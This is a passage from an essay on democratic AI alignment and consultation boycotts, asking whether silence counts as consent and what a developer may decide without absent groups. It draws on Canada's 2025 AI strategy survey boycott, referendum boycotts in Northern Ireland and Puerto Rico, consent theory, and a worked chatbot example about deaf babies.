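A simple approval threshold wouldn't protect them. Dong and colleagues compared such a threshold with the Disapproval Veto Core on 319 prompts from OpenAI's CoVal data, for which participants had ranked four answers and could mark any of them as unacceptable. For 50 prompts, accepting every answer with at least 50% approval let through at least one that the veto rule would have blocked. But for 52 prompts, the veto rule accepted an answer that fewer than half the participants approved, because the people who disapproved were too few or ranked the answers too differently to form a blocking group.

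Under the Disapproval Veto Core, people can also get a worse result by voting than by staying home. Suppose 11 of 100 voters find an option unacceptable and rank it last out of ten. Their 11% share is just enough to block it. Ten more people then join who also find it unacceptable but think several other options are even worse. The original 11 are now exactly 10% of the 110 voters, which is too few to block the option, and the newcomers can't help them because the two groups don't agree on enough better options. The option therefore gains society's consent after ten more people have rejected it. Dong and colleagues regularly saw such reversals in their experiments.

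The proposed alternative, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option, rather than with the total number of voters. Extra disapprovers don't change the number who approve, so they can't unblock an option. The rule also rejects any option that fewer than half the voters approve. Minorities get somewhat more power under this rule. If the other 80 voters in the earlier example approve of everything, the group of 20 has a ratio of 20 to 80, or 25%, and can block its two worst options.

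Neither rule helps people who stay away. If 15 of the 20 boycott the vote, five remain among 85 voters, or 5.9%. To block their worst option under the Disapproval Veto Core, they would have to prefer more than 94.1% of the options to it, but they prefer only 90%, so they can't block it. The 20 would keep their veto if up to 11 of them stayed home, since the other nine would be 10.1% of 89 voters, but they would lose it if a twelfth did. With 15 absent, they can't block the option under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core either, because five against 80 approvers is 6.25%, short of the 10% they need.

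A developer that knew the minority's true size could count each of the five ballots four times, restoring the group to 20 out of 100. Like simulated votes, this is easier to defend if the other 15 were too busy to vote than if they refused. If all 20 had boycotted, there would be no ballots to multiply and no rankings showing which option they found worst. A veto of this kind can protect a very small minority against a large majority, but only if its members report what they object to.

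## What happened when groups boycotted a consultation?

In October 2025, 41 Canadian organisations publicly refused to answer a government survey about AI. The survey covered national policy, such as research funding, investment and regulation, rather than how any model should behave. The boycott is still a useful example because the objectors explained themselves in writing, the government published what it received, and some of the people who stayed away later sent in their views by another route.

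### The thirty-day sprint

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, ran the consultation from 1 to 31 October to prepare a new AI strategy. People could answer 26 questions online or email their own submission. In September, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had appointed a task force of 27 experts to advise him.

The objectors' open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, appears on the website of the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, one of the signatories. It made three demands:

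- extend the deadline to 2 February 2026
- make the task force more representative and better able to deal with AI's harms
- rewrite the survey, which the signatories thought used leading language and put business interests first

The signatories said they would not validate what looked to them like an attempt to claim public support for a decision already made, and announced their own consultation instead. The Centre for Free Expression, a signatory, reported that 41 organisations and more than 120 individuals had joined by the start of November. An email of 24 October from Mckelvey (2025), in *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, shows that the organisers were still gathering names a week before the deadline. This left the government very little time to meet the demands.

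The complaint about the survey is easy to check because ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists all 26 questions. Seven were about commercialising AI and building up Canadian AI companies, including one about what would help those companies "own the podium". Three were about safe AI and public trust. None of the 26 asked whether Canada should want more AI. But people answered in their own words, so critics could object in response to almost any question, and many did. ISED reports that respondents worried about job losses and environmental harm, and that many wanted strict regulation of generative AI.

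The government had already made one small concession in response to the complaint about the task force. On 15 October, a group of 60 Black academics, professionals and allies wrote to the government because none of the 27 original members was Black. National Magazine's *A clear act of tokenism* reports that the government added a Black law student to the task force the same day. Gideon Christian, a law professor who had signed the letter, called the appointment tokenism because the student was not yet an expert in AI.

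### Who really stayed out

The word "boycott" covered several kinds of behaviour. The signatories of the open letter rejected the government's consultation, but the organisers submitted the letter to it, which makes the letter closer to a protest response than to an absence.

| Who | The official survey | What they sent instead |
|---|---|---|
| The signatories as a group | Refused to take part | The open letter |
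| OpenMedia, a digital rights group that signed | Refused to answer the questions | A policy paper addressed to the minister |
| Gideon Christian, who also signed | Refused to take part | No submission of his own |
| People and groups who couldn't meet the deadline | Didn't answer | In some cases, a submission to the rival consultation in 2026 |

OpenMedia (2025) refused to take part and offered other evidence instead. It had surveyed its own supporters in August and received 3,020 responses, and on 5 November it sent Solomon the results with its recommendations. Almost 60% of respondents were more worried about AI's harms than excited about its benefits, and 5% were more hopeful than concerned. The respondents follow a digital rights group and chose to reply, so their answers can't be taken to represent Canadian opinion, and neither can the government's figures.

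Christian came closest to staying out completely. In Policy Options (2025), he wrote that he had made no submission because he could not take any step that would lend moral legitimacy to the task force as it stood. He added that he would be happy to contribute once the government included Black voices meaningfully. But he signed the open letter, so he appears in the government's files as a signatory.

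The case in the last row of the table is the hardest for outsiders to recognise. *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (Marita, 2026) includes a forwarded email in which Cynthia Khoo, one of the organisers, told ministers that the views she was sending had been missing in October because of both "lack of capacity" and protest. The sign-on email had also described the rival consultation as a way to hear from people who couldn't meet the government's deadline. Organisations with enough staff to write a protest letter were therefore speaking partly for others that had been too busy to answer. A short deadline can cause both kinds of absence, since it shuts out small charities and gives larger ones a reason to object.

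The letter overstated the boycott by announcing that "Canadian civil society" was declining to participate. Other non-profit organisations sent submissions, which ISED summarised separately. Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reports that another coalition, which included the Ontario Nonprofit Network, also criticised the task force as dominated by industry but asked for a separate council alongside it.

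### How the refusal looked in the government's figures

ISED reported more than 11,300 participants and called the consultation the largest in its history. It also received close to 300 papers and letters that did not answer the survey questions. The open letter and OpenMedia's paper both fit that description. When a department files a refusal as a "supplementary" submission, it can summarise the policy ideas and omit the refusal. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, notes that the government's summary doesn't mention the controversy, though she considers the criticism an important result of the consultation.

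The boycott couldn't have noticeably reduced participation. The letter had 275 signatories by the end of March 2026, and if all of them had answered the survey, they would have been 2.4% of participants. An open call also has no normal level of turnout, so nobody could say that 11,300 participants was lower than it should have been.

A group that small can still change a close result. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit searched the responses for keywords, because ISED had not said how many people held each view. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. If each entry is one participant's submission, the difference is about 113 people. If the 275 signatories had all taken part, and had all written about harms and never about benefits, harms would have led by 36.2% to 34.8%. That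 reversal would be of little use to a policymaker, since participants would have brought up the two subjects about equally often either way. Keyword counts also don't separate people who fear a harm from people who think the fear is exaggerated.

Quebec's underrepresentation left a much larger gap in the data than the boycott did. Of the 3,132 respondents who gave their organisation's location, 7.6% were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. A few Quebec organisations signed the open letter, but far too few to account for the difference. Perhaps fewer Quebecers heard about the survey, or fewer of them answered the question about location. Quebec's low share went almost unnoticed, whereas the boycott attracted attention because its members announced it.

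Some evidence suggests that the government's summary would have played down the signatories' disagreement even if they had answered the survey. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared ISED's account of the task force's 32 reports with summaries he had two chatbots write. He concluded that the experts disagreed about how quickly and broadly to regulate AI, and that ISED had presented trust as a settled goal. Chatbot summaries are weak evidence for this charge, but ISED had published the reports, so anyone could check it. Scassa, another law professor, credits the department with also publishing the raw survey responses. Answering the survey would therefore have put the signatories' objections on the public record, even if the summary glossed over them.

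The government said in its defence that the survey had never been the only way to contribute. Its statement, quoted by the Saskatchewan radio station CJME, lists the task force, round tables and continuing contact with civil society groups among its other sources of advice. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it heard from nobody else, but it doesn't address the complaint that those most at risk had little time and few seats.

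### The rival consultation and the final strategy

The People's Consultation on AI opened on 21 January 2026, according to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's announcement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026). The organisers asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how to govern it. They offered guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged neighbours or colleagues to hold discussions and write up the results together. They later extended the deadline from 15 to 23 March, which gave people about two months to respond.

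The organizers of the People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, twelve of them from group discussions. They sent these to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The submissions include detailed proposals, such as the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association's call for mandatory human rights assessments of public-sector AI. But 65 is small compared with the 11,300 survey participants or the letter's 275 signatories. More than half of the signatories had committed in the autumn to taking part, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada (PACC). Some presumably ran out of time or felt that the letter had made their point.

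A rival process like this shows what the objectors wanted to say. It can't show how many Canadians agree with them, because people who disliked the government's consultation were the most likely to hear about the rival process and take part in it.

None of the letter's three demands was met. Scassa reports that the public got no extension, and the survey closed on schedule. The task force finished with 28 members, the number it already had on the day of the Black scholars' letter. The extension would have been easier to grant than it probably seemed in October, when Solomon's office planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025. The task force's reports didn't appear until early February, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) didn't launch the strategy until 4 June. The objectors' deadline would have left the government four months before that launch.

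It is harder to tell whether the boycott affected the strategy itself. In ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon's introduction cites more than 11,000 submissions and says that the document "reflects their voices". Its first pillar, protecting Canadians, includes promises of modern privacy and online safety laws, which the objectors would presumably welcome. Survey participants had asked for similar protections, though, so the promises aren't evidence that the boycott worked. The strategy also rests on the premise that adoption will bring AI's benefits, and sets a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. In their open letter, the objectors had asked the government to consider first whether those benefits justified the harm to people, the environment and democracy.

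ISED's next consultation on AI, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ran for two months, from 23 July to 23 September. Officials may have allowed more time because of the criticism, or they may simply have been in less of a hurry. The dispute over seats continued in October 2026, when AI by All's open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, called for permanent civil society representation on a new council that advises the prime minister.

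### Votes with a list of absentees

Canada's survey had no list of eligible participants, so nobody can calculate what share of them supported any position. That calculation is possible for the well-known boycotts of official votes in Northern Ireland in 1973 and Puerto Rico in 2012 and 2017, because officials had a register of voters. In these votes, political parties also told their supporters how to protest.

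| Vote | Form of protest | Turnout | Headline result | Share of all registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1973 | Boycott | 58.7% | 98.9% for staying in the United Kingdom | 57.5% |
| Puerto Rico, 2012 | Blank answers to the second question | 78.2% | 61.2% for becoming a US state | 34.7% |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Boycott | 23.0% | 97% for becoming a US state | 22.2% |

The Northern Irish poll asked whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland. Unionists, who wanted to stay, were a clear majority. The Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the main party of the nationalists who wanted a united Ireland, called for a boycott. Its leader, Gerry Fitt, said he wanted to avoid making the violence worse. Only about 6,500 people voted to join the Republic.

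The 98.9% figure is useless as a measure of opinion, but the boycott didn't change which side won. Of all registered voters, 57.5% voted to stay, so that side would have won even if everyone who didn't vote had voted against it.

Even in this boycott, many of the absentees probably weren't protesting. Three months later, the SDLP stood in an election for a new regional assembly, and turnout was about 72%. If the 28% who didn't vote in June would have stayed at home in March anyway, the boycott explains only about a third of the 41% who were absent. About 16% of the electorate voted for the SDLP in June, which supports a rough estimate of this size. The comparison isn't exact, because some people who skipped one vote will have taken part in the other.

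The British government took the poll as confirming Northern Ireland's place in the United Kingdom, and a law passed that year ruled out changing that status without a majority in a future poll. But the government did not treat the nationalists' boycott as acceptance of how the region was run. It negotiated with the SDLP, which entered a short-lived power-sharing government in January 1974.

Puerto Rico's 2012 vote had two questions. The first asked whether the island should keep its present status as a US territory, and 54% said no. The second asked everyone, including people who had voted to keep it, to choose between statehood, independence and a looser association with the United States. The Popular Democratic Party, which supported a form of the existing arrangement, objected that its preferred option wasn't listed and urged people to leave the second question blank.

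Comparing the two questions helps estimate how many voters withheld a valid answer to the second in protest. About 80,000 ballots had no valid answer to the first question, compared with about 515,000 for the second. Both questions were on the same ballot paper, so illness, work or distance from the polling station can't explain the additional 435,000. Some of those voters may have been undecided, but the size of the increase and the party's instructions make protest by far the most likely explanation. If every ballot is counted, including those with no valid answer, support for statehood falls from 61.2% to about 44%.

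Politicians counted or excluded blank answers depending on which result suited them. Supporters of statehood announced a majority, while the incoming governor, whose party had called for blank answers, cited the number of blanks. The White House said that a majority had chosen statehood on the second question. Congress didn't act on that reading, and in 2014 it set aside $2.5 million for voter education and another vote.

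When the island voted again in 2017, the Popular Democratic Party and the Independence Party both called for a boycott. Governor Ricardo Rosselló treated the 97% vote for statehood as a mandate and sent a delegation to Washington to ask for admission, but Congress did not grant it. The boycott by opponents doesn't fully explain the low turnout. Statehood received about 503,000 votes, compared with 834,000 in 2012, so many of its supporters must have left the island, changed their minds or stayed at home. Some may have seen little point in voting when the other side was boycotting.

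Three years later, a yes-or-no vote on statehood gave a better indication of what the absent voters thought. There was no major boycott, turnout was about 55%, and statehood won with 52.5%. Opinion may have shifted in the meantime, but a 45-point shift is very unlikely, so the 97% in 2017 reflected who had turned up.

### Recognising a boycott of an AI developer

These boycotts differ in how much an outsider can learn from them. In Northern Ireland and Puerto Rico, parties with a known number of supporters called the boycotts, and outsiders could use the register to count how many people were missing. In Canada, the public letter explained the reasons for the boycott and the rival consultation recorded the missing views, but the number of people who stayed away in protest is unknown.

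Withdrawing from a membership body is easier to recognise, because the member's name comes off a list. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 from the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded to discuss good practice with researchers and charities. The Partnership could no longer cite Access Now as a member. Access Now said that civil society's role there was shrinking, and that it hadn't seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or make them consult civil society systematically.

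Organisations have much less opportunity to boycott a developer's survey. Anthropic recruited individuals for its 2023 experiment, so an association of nurses or illustrators had no invitation to turn down. It could have asked its members not to take part, but few of them would have been on the survey company's panel. Microsoft's open call for comments on its draft code was closer to the Canadian consultation, because a group could publicly refuse to comment. Microsoft could then name the group in its report and link to any rules the group had written instead.

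A developer could also estimate the size of a protest by comparing how many people skip each of two questions, as on Puerto Rico's 2012 ballot. It could ask the same participants one question that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether a chatbot should admit when it doesn't know something, and one that a campaign group has told its supporters to leave blank. If 4% skip the first and 27% skip the second, the protest accounts for roughly 23% of participants. The developer would need to make the two questions equally easy to understand, and the estimate would still leave out everyone who refused to open the survey.

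## Does silence count as consent, and what may be specified without the absent?

A developer that knows which groups are missing, and roughly why, still has to decide what its model will do. The simplest justification for going ahead is that the absent people have accepted the result, because they had a fair chance to speak and knew that others would decide if they didn't. Clubs and committees work this way, and few could function if each decision needed every member's approval.

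The strength of this argument depends on what makes the chance fair. Political philosophers have debated that for more than three centuries, because most citizens have never explicitly agreed to obey their government either.

### Locke's highway and Simmons's boardroom

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people give "tacit consent" to a country's laws by enjoying any part of its territory, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or travel on the highway. This consent binds them only while the enjoyment lasts, so landowners can end it by selling their land and leaving. It doesn't make anyone a member of the society, which takes an express promise.

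By this reasoning, people would consent to a chatbot's rules by using it. But a traveller on the highway isn't answering a question, and can refuse only by staying off the roads. In 1976, the philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence can be consent, but only as a reply to a clear invitation to object. In his example, board members consent by staying silent when the company chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday and asks whether anyone objects.

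Simmons sets five conditions, all of which must hold for silence to count as consent. The table lists them, as summarized in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, and applies them to people missing from an AI consultation.

| Condition | Capacity absence | Protest absence |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear that consent is called for, and the person knows this | Fails if the invitation never arrived or the person couldn't read it | Usually fails, because nobody told the refusers that silence would count as agreement |
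| There is a definite and reasonable time to object, and the person knows how | Fails for a charity whose trustees meet after the deadline | Fails if moderators delete objections to the consultation itself |
| It is clear when the chance to object ends | Holds only for people who read the invitation | Usually holds |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Fails if it takes a free evening or good English | Fails if people can object only by taking part, which adds them to the participant count |
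| Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences | Usually holds | Usually holds, but perhaps not for people who depend on the sponsor for work or services |

Silence from people who were unable to answer almost never counts as consent, because whatever stopped them from answering usually stopped them from objecting too. Making a process formally open to everyone doesn't solve this. In the 1990s, Oregon held a widely praised public consultation on its health programme for people with low incomes, but the participants were mostly white, middle-class and healthy.

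A group that publishes its refusal has objected rather than stayed silent, as the 41 Canadian organisations did when they told their government no in writing. It is harder to interpret the silence of someone who closes the survey in disgust and tells nobody. A developer can't settle the matter by stating in the invitation that it will treat no reply as agreement. People who read the invitation would understand the convention, but a stranger can't create an obligation by sending someone a letter. The board members, by contrast, had joined a board that already treated silence as agreement.

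Membership also matters in an example from Edward's *Unintentional Consent*, which challenges Simmons's view that consent must be intentional. A board member is daydreaming when the chairman speaks and so doesn't object. Edward argues that this person may still have consented, because they are responsible for not listening, and may even have accepted when they joined that silence would count as consent. If so, people can consent by accident. But both reasons depend on having joined the board, and nobody has a duty to read email from an AI company.

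*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) defends a weaker version of Locke's view, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. A developer could then presume that absent people agree until a group published a refusal or the developer learned that some people couldn't read the survey. This rule would reward a developer for not asking why people were missing, so the presumption is reasonable only for a developer that has tried to find out.

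Simmons also separates consent from approval. Consent is an act that gives someone else a right, while approval is an attitude. A board member might consent to the Tuesday meeting out of embarrassment but hate the idea. So even if the developer could perfectly predict how absent people would have voted, it would learn only what they would approve of, not what they have agreed to.

### Why leaving is not a full exit

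Locke's traveller can end the obligation by leaving the country. A chatbot user can similarly switch to another chatbot or stop using one. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its user no more than a vegan supermarket does, as long as the user can easily shop elsewhere. If the assistant has become the standard way to shop, the people who wrote its rules may be coercing the user through it. Keeping several differently aligned AIs available could therefore prevent coercion without a vote.

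That protects users, but a deployed model also affects people who never use it. An illustrator can't switch away from a chatbot that other people are using to imitate her style, and a tenant can't choose which chatbot the landlord asks about evictions.

Skipping a survey doesn't keep people's data out of a model. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that web users constantly improve AI systems through their clicks, photos and movements, often without consent or pay. Refusal has more effect when a group controls something developers need. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the recordings from companies. They wanted Māori people to build any resulting technology and benefit most from it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*,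 count collective refusal like this as a form of participation.

### Good reasons to refuse

The fair-chance argument also assumes that a reasonable person would take part. The political theorist Iris Marion Young questioned this in a 2001 essay, later published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014). Young imagines a debate between a deliberative democrat, who thinks opponents should reason together until they reach terms everyone can accept, and an activist, who would rather protest outside.

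The deliberative democrat agrees with the activist that a meeting is illegitimate if it is secret or leaves people out, and she may join the protest. A case about welfare is harder for her. After the United States cut back welfare rights in 1996, a county department offers an anti-poverty group seats on a new advisory board. The board would have real influence over how the county runs its programmes. It could decide where to put welfare offices and how to administer help with childcare, but it could not add offices or decide who qualifies for the help or how much money there is for it. After several weeks of discussion, the group declines and pressures the state legislature instead.

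The deliberative democrat finds this counterproductive, since somebody has to run the programme and the group could make it fairer. The activist replies that the board's starting assumptions are unjust and that joining it would lend them legitimacy. Young thinks that people who recommend deliberation in very unequal societies have no satisfactory answer to this, although she defends both approaches as necessary. Opponents of a children's companion chatbot are in a similar position when they are surveyed on how it should talk but not on whether to sell it. Young's activists explain themselves in public, though, so her essay supports an announced boycott much better than an unexplained absence.

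*Representing Silence in Politics* (Brito Vieira, 2020) distinguishes silences of commission from silences of omission. A silence of commission is a deliberate refusal to speak. Members of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, for example, win seats in the British Parliament but have refused to take them since 1917. A silence of omission comes from being unable to speak, or from having given up because nobody listens. These roughly match protest absence and capacity absence, and Brito Vieira warns that one can turn into the other. People who stay away from a vote in protest may later do so out of resignation if nothing changes, so a developer shouldn't assume that a group that withdrew in protest three years ago is still protesting.

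Brito Vieira accepts that silence can mean consent where the convention is strong, as when wedding guests are asked to speak now or forever hold their peace. But she considers it deeply problematic to treat a lack of objections as authorisation in politics, because objecting takes some power, and the people with the least power are the least likely to object.

Critics of "participation washing" also object to how organisers use the people who do turn up. Sloane and colleagues use the term for involvement that makes control of a project look shared while giving participants little of it. Birhane and colleagues describe an early example from British Africa in the 1920s, where colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement. In AI, people are often involved too late. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*,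 cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, of which only ten involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose. In the other 70, anyone who objected to the purpose had no say in it.

This criticism undermines the argument from consent. If a developer cites participants as evidence of support and treats everyone else's silence as agreement, people can withhold support only by objecting publicly, and most have no means to do so. The criticism doesn't apply to every survey, since Sloane and colleagues accept short consultations if the organisers design them for a specific setting and reach the right people.

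### Why absence can't be a veto

A developer still doesn't have to wait for everyone. If any group could block a rule by staying away, a developer with 30 groups to satisfy would probably never change anything, and its own text would stay in force. Groups would also have a reason to stay away, as opponents do when a vote requires a quorum. The people who did take part have claims too, and some of them may badly need the new rule.

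Speaking for the absent is risky as well. In the 1960s, according to Brito Vieira, Black Power groups in cities such as Chicago presented themselves as the real silenced majority. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed to a "silent middle" of black Americans to resist those militants. Both sides claimed the support of people who had said nothing, and no one could tell from that silence which was right. An advocacy group that tells an AI developer what "the community" thinks may also be wrong, particularly if its staff are richer or more political than the people it describes.

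Brito Vieira suggests checking for two dangers: that representatives don't answer to the interests of the people they speak for, and that they act in those people's place and leave them no part to play. A spokesperson who publishes specific positions, asks members about them and can lose the job is less likely to do either than one who only claims to know what they want.

A developer may sometimes act without a group's consent, but it then needs another justification. Election results legitimately bind people who stayed home because the law gives everyone an equal vote and another chance to vote a few years later. A developer's survey of 1,000 people offers neither unless the developer builds in something similar.

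### One rule, six options

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should answer parents who have just learned that their baby is deaf. The proposed rule is to recommend a cochlear implant, a surgically implanted hearing device, and to mention sign language only if the parents ask. 78% agree. Many Deaf people who sign see themselves as a linguistic minority and not as patients, but hardly any of them are among the participants. The developer's staff wrote the existing rule, under which the chatbot tells parents only to see a doctor.

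In the capacity case, the survey was available only in written English, which is a second language for many signers. In the protest case, the survey had a good signed version, but the national Deaf association told its members to refuse to take part because the company had trained a model on their videos without asking. The developer has six options in each case.

**Adopting the participants' result** is hard to defend in the capacity case, because a signed version might take only six weeks. The size of the national majority doesn't settle much, since the rule affects signers' community far more than it affects most participants, and signers are too few to overturn a 78% majority whatever they think. In the protest case, the developer has a better claim to proceed, because signers had a usable way to answer. It should print the association's refusal beside the 78% and not describe the rule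 as agreed. It also shouldn't assume it knows what signers think of the rule, because the association's complaint was about the videos.

**Keeping the existing default** isn't neutral, even if it looks cautious. The developer wrote the default, which already favours the medical view by sending every parent to a doctor without mentioning sign language. In the capacity case, a stopgap default needs an end date. Otherwise the developer will keep its own text for as long as it puts off the signed version. In the protest case, people who reject the developer would be left with its rule, and the developer could blame them for the lack of change.

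One option is to leave the choice to users or local groups. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that alignment always reflects some narrow group's preferences, so developers should tailor it to particular communities and uses. In this case, parents could choose between a medical answer and one that covers both options, or a Deaf charity could run its own version. This approach works well for rules that mainly affect the person choosing, such as how formal the chatbot is, but here the parents would choose and the baby would live with the result. The developer would still have to pick a default, which many parents would never change. A small charity may lack the staff to maintain its own version, and a boycotting association is unlikely to build on the company's product.

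**The developer can reserve a veto or a reopening clause for the absent.** A reopening clause commits the developer to reconsider the rule on stated terms, for example if the association or 200 signers ask within two years. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) support the general idea in *Participatory AI*, arguing that designers can't finalise an AI system in advance and must keep negotiating it with the people it affects. In the capacity case, the clause lets signers take part once they can read the question. In the protest case, it lets the association take part after the dispute over the videos without having endorsed anything in the meantime. But surgery is hard to undo, and the clause does nothing for families who act on the chatbot's advice before the rule is reconsidered.

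A veto would be stronger, because the rule couldn't take effect until Deaf representatives approved it. That is reasonable for a rule that mainly affects one group, but somebody has to be willing to approve or reject the rule. During a boycott perhaps nobody would be, and the rule would stay blocked indefinitely. If the veto lapsed when nobody used it, the developer would again be treating silence as consent.

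Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public where it lacks technical expertise. This is probably the best option in the capacity case. The developer could pay the association to consult its members in sign language and publish how it did so, and members who disliked the outcome could hold their leaders accountable by replacing them. In the protest case, the association has already represented its members by refusing. If the developer found another Deaf person to fill the seat, it would choose a representative for people who had declined to send one. The developer could still read what the association has published about implants and cite it under the association's name.

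The developer could **stop the chatbot from advising on deaf babies** and have it give contact details for clinics and Deaf organisations instead. Parents with urgent questions would lose a source of help, and some would ask a different chatbot with worse rules. That is probably acceptable for the six weeks that a signed survey takes. In the protest case, withdrawing the advice wouldn't resolve the complaint about the videos. It would be a more fitting response if the association objected to chatbots giving parents such advice at all, but the developer would still have to weigh that objection against the parents' needs.

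In the capacity case, the developer could combine these options by suspending the advice, paying the association to run a signed consultation, and deciding once the answers are in. The protest case depends more on how lasting the harm might be. For a rule about tone, the developer could adopt the participants' result, record the refusal, and include a clause for reopening the decision. For advice that may lead to surgery on a child, it would do better to suspend the advice while it tries to settle the complaint about the videos. It should also publish a date for reviewing the suspension, so that the boycott doesn't become a permanent veto.

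### Who should choose among the options

In the example, the developer makes all these choices itself. The Democracy Levels Framework, as Bachmann and colleagues describe it, grades public involvement in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A developer that asks the public about a rule and then decides alone what to do about the absent is close to the consultation end. Peter and Devlin also place Anthropic's 2023 experiment there, and report that the company adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

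Steingrüber and Baum examine whether the affected public should have more control. The main argument in favour is that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove whose are correct, so a developer that imposes its own has no good answer to someone who rejects them. If everyone affected has a say, the result has a political justification even without a philosophical one. People may also know better than experts what is good for them.

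The arguments against are also serious. Any voting procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, that some affected people may reject. What everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a model, and whoever fills in the rest would again impose their views on others. Experts could also use decision rules for moral uncertainty, which weight each rival moral view. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may be insufficient, and favour combining them while preventing any one AI from becoming unavoidable.

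The problem of procedure is worse when people are absent in protest, because they have rejected the procedure itself. Bachmann and colleagues propose that the weight each group gets should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. A group could boycott the council too. But a council independent of the developer would at least remove one common reason for refusing, and it could judge whether the developer had done enough to reach people.

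Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies can't replace democratic politics, and that matters of significant public concern need stronger forms of legitimacy. A legislature or health regulator could decide whether chatbots may advise the parents of deaf babies at all. Its decision would cover every developer, and Deaf citizens who boycotted one company's survey would still have their votes. But legislatures are slow and can neglect small minorities too. A single national rule would also remove some of the variety that Steingrüber and Baum rely on to prevent coercion.

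Who decides could sensibly depend on how easily the decision can be undone. A developer could choose among temporary measures, such as a default with an end date or a user setting, provided it announced before the consultation which one it would use if a group was missing. When the harm could be permanent, an outside body should decide whether to override a group's known objection, because the developer has a commercial interest in the answer.
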